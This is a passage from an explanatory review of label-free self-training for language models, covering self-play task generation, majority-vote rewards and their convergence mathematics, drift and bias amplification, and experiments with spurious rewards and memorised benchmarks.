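If the remainder question were a Python task, its success rate would be 2 in 8 and the proposer would earn 0.75, regardless of how common the wrong answer was. The formula gives a larger reward for tasks that are rarely solved, with 0.875 for one correct answer in eight and 0.5 for four in eight, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

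Running the code largely solves the problem of wrong answers, but the mix of tasks can still become lopsided. For two of the three task types, the proposer sees a random selection of its own past tasks and is told to write something different. Every valid task joins the stock, even if it earned no reward, so past tasks could easily carry a skew forward. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, however, including them improved performance more than training the proposer did. The full system averaged 46.8 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8 without past tasks in the prompt and 45.4 with past tasks but no training for the proposer.

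Voting and Python are little help in scoring responses to open-ended requests. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a separate reward model to score the solver's responses, and the challenger's basic reward is the negative of their average score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct plays both roles. After 1,000 iterations, one of the challenger's requests was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, a task the solver called "highly challenging, if not impossible". Some runs ended in what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one particular reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python code.

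To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score of up to seven points that counts toward both roles' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model assigns the score, and one of the points is for an instruction that is "clear, specific, and well-structured". In a later run that started from an already trained model, the method lowered results on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. They think this is probably because their algorithm favours queries in a structured, orderly style. If so, the skew came from the wording of the prompts, since the loop had no seed examples.

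Rewards based on difficulty can also lower the quality of the questions. In experiments on formal theorem proving, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that the generated problems got worse when the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's performance. This decline became visible because the runs were longer than earlier ones. Wei and colleagues illustrate another way questions can get worse, in which the proposer pads them with story text that adds no new constraint to reason about.

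### Open-ended tasks: G-Zero and J-Zero

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a reward model by having the proposer write a hint h along with each question q. The solver, which they call the generator, first answers without the hint, producing tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The proposer's main reward measures how much the hint lowers the probability of that answer:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

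A large δ means the generator would have been much less likely to write the same answer after reading the hint. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens only when the question is hard for the generator and the hint supplies something it lacks. To get the reward, they subtract from δ a penalty for hints over 200 characters and another for questions that resemble many others in the batch. Suppose a 400-character hint lowers the answer's average log-probability from −0.5 to −0.9, and the question's group of near-duplicates makes up 5% of the batch. The reward is then 0.4 − 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.29.

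The generator also answers each question with the hint in view. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The hinted answer is treated as the better one, and nothing checks whether the hint is true. A hint that Sydney is the capital of Australia would make an answer naming Canberra less likely, and so raise δ. Huang and colleagues train the generator only on pairs in the lower half of the δ range, mainly for stability. This may remove the most extreme cases, but a subtly wrong hint could still get through. Their proof that the generator improves covers an idealised version of the method, and its guarantee weakens as more of the preferences are wrong.

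*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps a reward model, called the judge, but trains it along with the challenger and the solver. The judge scores the solver's responses from 0 to 1. The solver's reward is this score, and the challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, minus a penalty for repetition. The solver trains on the questions from a larger pool where its scores vary most. Chu and colleagues update the judge because a fixed one would eventually stop distinguishing good responses from better ones.

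To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, Chu and colleagues build pairs in which one response should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because the challenger has not been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the solver's single attempt at the whole task. They checked these assumptions on pairs from a Qwen3-4B-Base run, with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. The solver's answer won 87.9% of comparisons at the start and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21.1% in the first iteration and less than half until the fourth, so by Claude's judgement most of those early labels were backwards. Still, leaving out the assembled answers lowered the final score by 1.64 points, which suggests that the later pairs helped more than the early ones hurt.

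### What stands in for the seeds

Every loop starts with some outside input, even though several of these systems are advertised as "zero data". That label is accurate if "data" means human-written example tasks.

| System | Example tasks at the start | Other outside input |
|---|---|---|
| SeRL | 500 problems | Prompt for a mathematics teacher |
| R-Zero | None | Prompt for writing questions |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | None | A named topic |
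| Language Self-Play | None | Prompt with slots for a task and a template; quality criteria; a reward model |
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program | Three task types; Python |
| G-Zero | None | Prompt for writing questions and hints |
| J-Zero | None | Prompt for writing questions; a reward model as the first judge |

Absolute Zero starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the loop could start without it. Before any training, the model writes 256 programs, which are the first examples used in later prompts. These programs serve as seed data, but because the starting model wrote them, they reflect the kinds of programs it tends to write.

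Naming a topic in the prompt can also give the model a lot of information. Chen and colleagues asked the model for three-digit arithmetic problems and tested it on three-digit multiplication. They also asked for word problems with linear equations and tested it on linear equations. The model saw no test questions, but the prompt steered its practice toward the test.

Language Self-Play and J-Zero are the least strictly label-free of these methods. Both use ready-made reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which were trained on preference data that people helped to curate. Earlier human ratings therefore still influence every reward, although the training loops collect no new ones.

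### Whether seeds narrow or widen the range of tasks

A loop without seeds may start from a narrower range of tasks than a loop with seeds if it relies on the model's own idea of a task. To compare the two, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, generated 1,000 queries under each of several conditions, some with seeds drawn from Self-Instruct's 175 tasks and some without seeds. They measured the variety of each set with the Vendi score.

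The score starts from a table K of similarities between all pairs of n queries, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

It measures the effective number of different queries. A thousand copies of one query score 1, and a thousand queries with nothing in common score 1,000. Two queries with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

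Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most varied task sets, with variety scores of 12.0 and 11.1. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. The seeds scored 20.0, and prompting with the whole seed set, which Yu and colleagues associate with SeRL, scored 29.1. Adding a few examples to the prompt, as in Self-Instruct, or developing new tasks from one seed at a time gave variety closer to that of the seeds. The models also differed a good deal from one another when they had no seeds, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their earlier training.

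The difference in set size may explain part of the gap between 29.1 and 20.0, since 1,000 queries have more room for variety than 175. It doesn't explain the gap between 29.1 and 12.0, because both of those sets contain 1,000 queries. The score doesn't measure quality or stereotypes. Most importantly, the experiment covers a single round of generation. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on the queries and then ask it for more.

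They argue, however, that tasks grown from seeds become less varied over many rounds. The proposer extends the formats and topics in the seeds, early rewards favour some of these directions over others, and the proposer then writes more tasks in the favoured directions. The range of tasks narrows and topical biases build up, though benchmark scores may not reveal this at first. The argument is compatible with their measurements, since seeds could widen the first batch and repeated training could still narrow later ones. But it remains a prediction, and testing it would require measuring variety after every round, in loops with and without seeds. The same argument applies to loops without human-written seeds, which would build on the model's own first tasks. In this experiment, those tasks were less varied to begin with.

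Accuracy results suggest that human-written tasks can help a loop. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) used real coding questions that a model could not solve after ordinary training with correct answers. The proposer writes an easier version of one of these questions, then a harder version of the easier one, working back toward the original. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this method beat unguided self-play by 2.5% when the solver had 20 attempts at each problem. It also solved some of the hard questions that no comparison method could.

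In a comparison by Wei and colleagues using Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero averaged 53.8% across nine benchmarks. R-Few, which guides the proposer with human examples, averaged 55.1%, though that figure comes from another team's paper. Wei and colleagues' own method reached 57.4% without any outside tasks, by recording the solver's recurring errors and aiming new questions at them. Human examples therefore seem to be one of several useful ways to guide the proposer, but these scores don't measure whether the range of tasks narrowed during training.

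## What the mathematics predicts

He et al. calculated where training with a majority-vote reward leads, taking one question at a time, and found that the most common answer takes over, whether or not it is correct. Work on other self-training loops helps explain why. The takeover comes from rewarding some outputs over others, and a model that trains on its own output without this selection behaves quite differently.

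### The vote as a calculation

The calculation starts from the objective given earlier, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For any fixed reward, a standard formula gives the distribution that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A vote reward has only two values, so the formula multiplies the probability of every rollout with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other probability by 1, before rescaling. If the majority answer has total probability p, its new probability is

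$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by $e^{1/\beta}$. He et al. then make the updated model the new reference, hold another vote and repeat.

Suppose the shares in the earlier example of eight rollouts are the model's true probabilities, and β = 1. The odds then grow by a factor of about 2.72 per round:

| Completed rounds | "4" (wrong) | "13" (correct) | "7" (wrong) |
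|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.121 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The correct answer stays twice as likely as "7" throughout, because the reward treats all minority answers alike. All the numbers would be unchanged if "4" were the correct answer.

A β of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but is far larger than the values researchers use. With DeepSeekMath's 0.04, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and one complete round would leave the other answers with a combined probability of less than one in a hundred billion. Real training takes only a small step toward each round's optimum. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model instead of moving each round, training with β = 1 would stop when the probability of "4" reached 0.819. With β = 0.04, "4" would end up with almost all the probability even if the reference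 stayed fixed.

### What the theorem needs

The theorem explicitly assumes that the majority answer is the same in every round and that its probability p rises each time. He and colleagues conclude that p approaches 1 geometrically, with 1 − p shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. The final model would give only the original majority answer, in the same mix of wordings the starting model used for it.

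These assumptions don't guarantee that p converges to 1, because a probability can keep rising without getting close to 1. If p rose from 0.625 by 0.05, then 0.025, then 0.0125 and so on, it would satisfy both assumptions and never pass 0.725. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's optimum, and under this assumption p does converge to 1.

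The stated rate holds only if every update goes all the way to the optimum, and even then only as p nears 1. In the table, the gap shrinks to 48%, 42% and 39% of its previous size in the three rounds, approaching 37%. If each update covers only a fraction η of the distance, each round near the end multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. With η = 0.1 and β = 1, this factor is 0.94, and "4" takes about 40 rounds to reach 0.971 instead of three. The proof also applies the end-stage factor to the whole run, although the gap shrinks more slowly at first. Using the factor for the starting value of p fixes this step and changes only the speed, not the end point.

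He et al. checked the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts, never lost its lead, and had 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. But its growth was uneven, and on one problem its odds grew 1.5-fold between steps 10 and 15 and almost 11-fold between steps 15 and 20. The runs therefore support the predicted end point better than they support a constant rate.

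Votes in ordinary training are much smaller, so chance affects them more. With the starting probabilities in the table, a new vote among eight rollouts picks "13" about 11% of the time if ties are broken at random. A few lucky votes early in training could put another answer in the lead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models training as a race between answers, in which a question locks in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In its experiments, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of 1,792 locked-in questions. Assuming a stable majority is therefore reasonable late in training but doubtful at the start. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids this problem by using each answer's average reward over all possible votes. It proves that the answer with the highest initial probability then wins, provided there is no tie for first place and every possible output starts with a nonzero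 probability. Because of the averaging, the proof leaves out the chance effects that can change which answer wins in actual training.

Larger votes reduce the role of luck, but they also make a wrong answer more likely to win when the model favors it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* considers questions with two possible answers, where the model's most likely answer is wrong whenever a single rollout has less than a 50% chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, a vote among five rollouts picks the wrong answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 does so about 95% of the time.

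### Sharpening and hidden knowledge

He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards with what they call a proof sketch. The sketch works only if a more probable response always earns a higher reward. Each update then widens the gap in probability between the two responses, so the more probable one still earns more at the next update. They exclude self-certainty, which they say needs a separate analysis. The condition holds when the reward is the response's probability. It can fail for the average log-probability per token, which the sketch is also meant to cover, because a long response can have a higher average than a shorter, more probable one. Their broader claim that all rewards computed from the model's own signals sharpen its initial preferences is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't establish it for every reward.

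Sharpening can also be useful, and an earlier paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), offers a theory of when. Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, yet it often improves scores. The paper suggests that this is because models have knowledge they rarely express. Finding the most probable response to a prompt can be extremely hard, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Training can use the easy calculation to make good but rare responses common.

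In the version they analyse, the reward is a response's log-probability under the starting model, which is also the fixed reference. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results. If the three answers in the example were complete responses, their probabilities would go from 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.833, 0.133 and 0.033. In practice, many different responses can share an answer, so the most probable response may not contain the most common answer.

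The cost of sharpening depends on how often the starting model already produces its most probable response, $y^*(x)$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If that response has a one in 1,000 chance on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples that grows nearly in proportion to the coefficient. Exploring new responses during training can sometimes avoid this growth.

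None of these theorems implies that the most probable response is correct, and Huang and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. When Phi-3.5-Mini answered MATH problems, correct responses were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Sharpening improves accuracy where this holds, but would reduce it on the remainder question.

### Training without selection

Suppose the model instead trains on its rollouts with no vote or reward, and learns to match their frequencies. Eight rollouts might contain four, five or six 4s. The share of 4s can rise or fall, but its expected value stays at 0.625. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves this for simple models that count words and are repeatedly refitted to their own text. The process matches Wright–Fisher drift, the standard genetic model of how a trait's frequency changes by chance in a finite population without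 natural selection.

Drift still destroys variety, because an answer that disappears by chance can't return. An answer with a 12.5% share has a 34% chance of not appearing in eight samples. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that a loop trained only on its own latest output keeps the same average behaviour across all possible runs, although each run eventually collapses. With a fixed number of samples per round, collapse takes a finite but random number of rounds.

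Because drift doesn't change the expected shares, each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its starting share. In the example, "4" would win 62.5% of the time, "13" 25% and "7" 12.5%. Over 1,000 similar but independent questions, drift would leave average accuracy at about 25%, whereas idealised vote training would reduce it to zero. Larger samples weaken drift but don't weaken the push from a vote in the same way. With drift, a typical one-round change is 17 percentage points with eight samples and 1.5 points with 1,000.

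*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that when a model is repeatedly retrained on samples selected according to a reward, the expected reward rises and its variance collapses. Errors that score well under this reward can therefore become more common with each round.

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, covers both cases. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning. Let s measure a trait that anyone can see in the response itself, such as flattery, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

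$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose three of the five rollouts that answer "4" begin with "Clearly", and none of the other rollouts do. One full vote update with β = 1 raises the share of responses beginning with "Clearly" from 37.5% to 49%. A spurious pattern can spread this way even though the reward does not depend on the word. When training has no selection, ω favours no trait on average, and only drift remains. The equation is an identity that holds for any update, so it cannot predict which traits will correlate with reward. That requires experiments, which Soubki and colleagues began with small models.

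### Samplers and iterated learning

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) applies similar reasoning to models whose outputs end up in later training data. In its example, photographs of female health workers don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds are labeled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the more likely label labels them all "nurse", which makes the data more skewed. A model that behaves like a sampler assigns "nurse" two-thirds of the time, which keeps the proportion the same.

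They call a training method consistently calibrated if, on average, the bias of its output differs from the bias of its training data by at most δ. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, amplification never exceeds

$$\frac{m + k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 1,000 human labels and 3,000 model labels per round, and a δ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 8 points however long the loop runs. With no new human labels, m is zero and this limit disappears, and a more detailed version of the bound grows slowly without end. If each round adds as many model labels as there were human labels at the start, the bound reaches 3δ after ten rounds and 5.2δ after 100. This version assumes that the original human labels stay in the training data, but a label-free loop has none. A majority vote also starts with a large δ, because turning a two-thirds majority into a unanimous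 one is a change of 33 points.

In experiments on text generation, Taori and Hashimoto found that toxicity and repetition grew over successive rounds. Sampling was much more stable than beam search, a method that looks for high-probability text.

The theory of iterated learning, which psychologists use to study how languages and beliefs pass between people, makes a similar distinction. Each learner sees examples from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind them and produces examples for the next. All learners start with the same beliefs about which hypotheses are likely, called the prior. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) assume that each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. They prove that the chain settles at a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak, so a slight initial preference can become a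 near-certainty. If a filter between generations rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles among the rest. They argue that language models learning from examples in a prompt behave roughly like these learners, but accept that practical training methods don't meet all the assumptions.

Choosing the most probable hypothesis, as learners do under Ren and colleagues' rule, is itself a form of selection. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, describe the chain of learners as a Gibbs sampler, a random process whose long-run frequencies settle to a fixed distribution. Their description applies when learners draw a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, and the frequencies then match the prior. If the prior is split 60 to 40 between two hypotheses, about 60% of later learners hold the first one, whereas all of them could under Ren and colleagues' rule. The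 seed data eventually have no influence when learners draw at random, but may still affect which peak the chain reaches when learners choose the most probable hypothesis. A bias in the seed data could therefore fade while one in the starting model takes over.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested these ideas with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations. For each generation, they fine-tuned the original base model on up to 50,000 passages from the previous one. They measured compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificially regular seed text, it started at 0.52, rose to 0.54 and ended at 0.33. The final scores were therefore close despite very different seeds, but the rise before the fall doesn't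 fit a simple account of one bias growing steadily. Keeping only the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest prevented the fall, while keeping a random 70% did not.

Even the unfiltered run involved some selection, because Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8. This setting raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the example's three answers were single tokens, it alone would raise the share of 4s from 0.625 to 0.69. Many loops that seem to have no selection also select in this way.

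### A condition for self-play

Once nearly all rollouts agree, voting provides almost no further training signal. A system that writes its own tasks can move on to new ones, but the solver must be able to learn something from them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that lasting improvement requires the amount of learnable information in the loop's data to increase from round to round.

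They define learnable information through compression. Among all models P within a given size and computing budget, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where X is the data, |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the unpredictability that remains. The length of the best model's description, which they call epiplexity, stands for the learnable information. A thousand copies of one sum contain little, because a tiny model describes them. Random digits also contain little, because no model helps to predict them. Varied problems with a common underlying method contain more.

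A loop can increase this quantity without outside facts because some tasks are much easier in one direction than the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a proposer can multiply the primes and ask the solver to recover them. To sustain the increase, Liu and colleagues recommend proposers and checkers that improve along with the solver, a growing model or computing budget, and an active search for outside material.

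Liu and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but limited. In a coding loop modelled on Absolute Zero, epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems fell into a few patterns. This fits the proposed condition, but they do not show a loop in which steadily rising epiplexity accompanied lasting improvement. They also describe the experiments as small-scale and note that few researchers have tested the measure.

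The condition doesn't require the data to be true. The digit-sum shortcut is a compact rule, so tasks and answers built on it could contain plenty of learnable information. Liu and colleagues accept that this information may not help with the task and advise tracking accuracy as well. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses the measure to weight updates to the proposer and solver, but still takes the solver's pseudo-labels from a majority vote. *SCOPE* (2026) applies the condition by building tasks from documents that the solver doesn't see and has to search for.

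### Effects between tasks

The convergence theorem treats each question as if it had its own table of answer probabilities. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters. If a small training step on question A moves the parameters by $\eta g_A$, where η is now the learning rate, the log-probability of answer b to question B changes by approximately

$$\eta\; g_A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid B)$$

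This can be positive or negative, so reinforcing a wrong answer to one question may help or harm the answer to another.

He and colleagues found that training on one problem can correct a model's answers to others. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a confidence reward, separately on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Training reinforced those errors, but the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a similar effect with a majority-vote reward. Of 134 problems from the hardest level of MATH-500, 66 began with a wrong majority, and 13 of these had a correct majority by step 20. That is about three times the rate expected from sampling noise, and the paper attributes the corrections to training on other problems. A theorem that assumes the majority answer stays the same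 cannot predict such corrections.

He and colleagues observed the harmful case in another test, where they updated the model 1,024 times using rewards from a single initial round of voting. The vote reward reached its maximum, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems fell to zero, which no theorem about individual questions could have predicted.

The theory also treats the tasks as fixed. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the inputs always come from the same distribution, and He and colleagues follow one question at a time. When a proposer changes the mix of tasks, a bias can grow even if the model answers each question the same way as before. Suppose a model uses a mistaken shortcut on 60% of remainder questions and 10% of all others. If remainder questions go from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the model's overall use of the shortcut rises from 20% to 35%.

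The proposer's reward could also shift the mix of questions the other way. Once 97% of the solver's answers to a remainder question are "4", R-Zero's challenger earns little reward for questions like it, so training should push it to write fewer of them. The mistake would then appear less often in the training data, but the solver would still be just as likely to make it when given such a question.

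## Comparisons with labelled training: where the gains come from

On mathematics benchmarks, a model trained on majority votes usually scores close to the same model trained on true answers. If the majority were often wrong, the vote-trained model should score much lower. Some of these models also improve when trained on random rewards, so the gains need not come from the votes.

### Votes against true answers

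Fang and colleagues tested SeRL's voting separately from its task-writing. They trained each model on the full MATH training set of 7,500 problems, once with true answers and once with majority votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ASDiv contains elementary word problems, and TabMWP contains problems that come with tables.

| Model | Reward | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | ASDiv | College Math | TabMWP |
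|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before training | 47.6 | 22.5 | 84.6 | 35.2 | 46.4 |
| | True answers | 49.7 | 24.1 | 88.9 | 36.4 | 69.9 |
| | Majority vote | 49.8 | 24.8 | 88.6 | 37.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | 74.2 | 48.8 | 93.5 | 54.3 | 75.5 |
| | True answers | 74.8 | 50.9 | 94.3 | 55.5 | 72.7 |
| | Majority vote | 75.4 | 51.2 | 94.4 | 55.5 | 74.5 |

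Training on the votes worked about as well as training on the true answers, but not clearly better. Llama's lead of 0.1 points on MATH-500 is half a question, far less than the standard error of about 2.2 points for a score near 50% on 500 questions. Training on the true answers added only 2.1 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen, so there was little room for a difference between the two methods.

Majority votes can stand in for true answers when the majority is mostly right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled Qwen2.5-3B 64 times on each MATH-500 problem. Very frequent answers were generally correct and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be right or wrong. On a set of questions with few answers in that middle range, votes and true answers would give nearly the same rewards.

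In SeRL's full loop, which starts from 500 seed problems, Llama's MATH-500 score rose from 47.6% to 48.6%, 50.4% and then 52.6% over three rounds. Qwen's rose from 74.2% to 75.8%. Llama's final score is higher than the 49.7% it reached when trained on true answers, but that labelled run lasted only one round, and SeRL was 1.1 points behind after its own first round. The steady rise also depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO instead of Reinforce++, Llama's score fell from 50.4% after the first round to 49.2% after the second and 48.6% after the third.

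On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 responses did not keep improving over the rounds of SeRL. The models were apparently sharpening, or learning to give in one attempt the answer they would otherwise have reached by voting. On MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, training on true answers raised Llama's score from 34.0% to 36.1%, while three rounds of SeRL raised it to 35.1%. Qwen's score barely changed with either method.

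Two other methods in the same comparison made Llama worse. When the model graded its own responses, its MATH-500 score fell to 32.7% after three rounds. With a method that used correct answers to choose pairs of better and worse responses, the score ended at 42.5%. So correct answers didn't guarantee an improvement, and how a method used them also mattered.

### Rewards that carry no information

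Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward matters. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. One reward went to responses that matched the true answer, and another to responses that matched the most common answer among 64 responses sampled once before training. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only questions whose most common answer was wrong and rewarded responses that gave it. The format reward went to any response with something in its answer box, and the random reward went to each response with a probability of 50%.

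Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 and used Python code in 65% of its responses.

| Reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) | Accuracy at step 150 | Responses with Python at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 | 78.2% | 47% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.4% | 72% |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.6% | 86% |
| Random | 21.4 | 65.0% | 82% |
| Format | 13.8 | 71.4% | 93% |

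Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewards based on true answers. If the effects simply add up, the information in the votes contributed about 6 points and the correct answers another 2.

Python use explains part of this. The model could not run code, so it wrote a program and then predicted its output. Before training, its responses were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, so using code more often could raise the score. Shao and colleagues got a similar effect without training by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

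At step 150, the runs with true answers and majority votes were within two points of each other in accuracy, but Python use had fallen to 47% with true answers and risen to 72% with votes. Voting had therefore amplified a habit of the starting model. This habit was useful and the amplification was modest, but a harmful habit could grow in the same way without affecting accuracy.

Comparing accuracy with and without labels can therefore show whether the labels helped the model answer correctly, but not whether a bias grew. Testing for that requires measuring the bias before and after both kinds of training. The labelled run is not a neutral baseline, because Python use also rose sharply there before it fell.

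Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses but was more accurate without it (61.5% against 39.9%). Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language. Random and wrong-answer rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on the same range of models, it consistently improved the Qwen models but often failed to improve the others.

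It may seem odd that random rewards change a model in any consistent direction, since they favour no response on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout, and let ε be the clipping limit, here 0.2. With random rewards, the average push on the token is proportional to

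$$\begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Clipping tends to favour whatever the model was already likely to write. For a token that started at 2% probability, the downward push applies above 2.4%. A token that started at 85% would have to pass 102%, which is impossible, so on average any push it gets is upward.

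When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. This test isn't conclusive, because two of the ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, and the third gave erratic results, with some runs improving by chance. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they give clipping as the main explanation and state that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

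### Recall of familiar problems

A model can also answer a benchmark question correctly because the question and its solution were in its original training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
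|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly. It failed to complete the problems in the two newer sets, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones and was not guessing their endings.

The gains from uninformative rewards also shrink on newer questions. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while rewards based on true answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. TTRL's large gain on AIME 2024 was with the same model. The set-ups differ, but some of that gain might have occurred even without informative votes.

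To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step calculations. With correct rewards, the model's score rose steadily and passed the best result from 16 attempts by the starting model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought marginal gains at most, which faded on the longer problems. A reward that favoured incorrect answers quickly ruined performance.

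Wu and colleagues conclude that recall was the main reason random rewards had worked. The experiment supports this but also changed other things. Exact answers were so rare that they replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with one that gives partial credit for being close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where a is the model's answer, b the true answer and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Long arithmetic is also a different skill from solving competition problems. And they didn't try an ordinary majority vote on the new problems, so the results show that useless rewards fail there, not that label-free rewards do.

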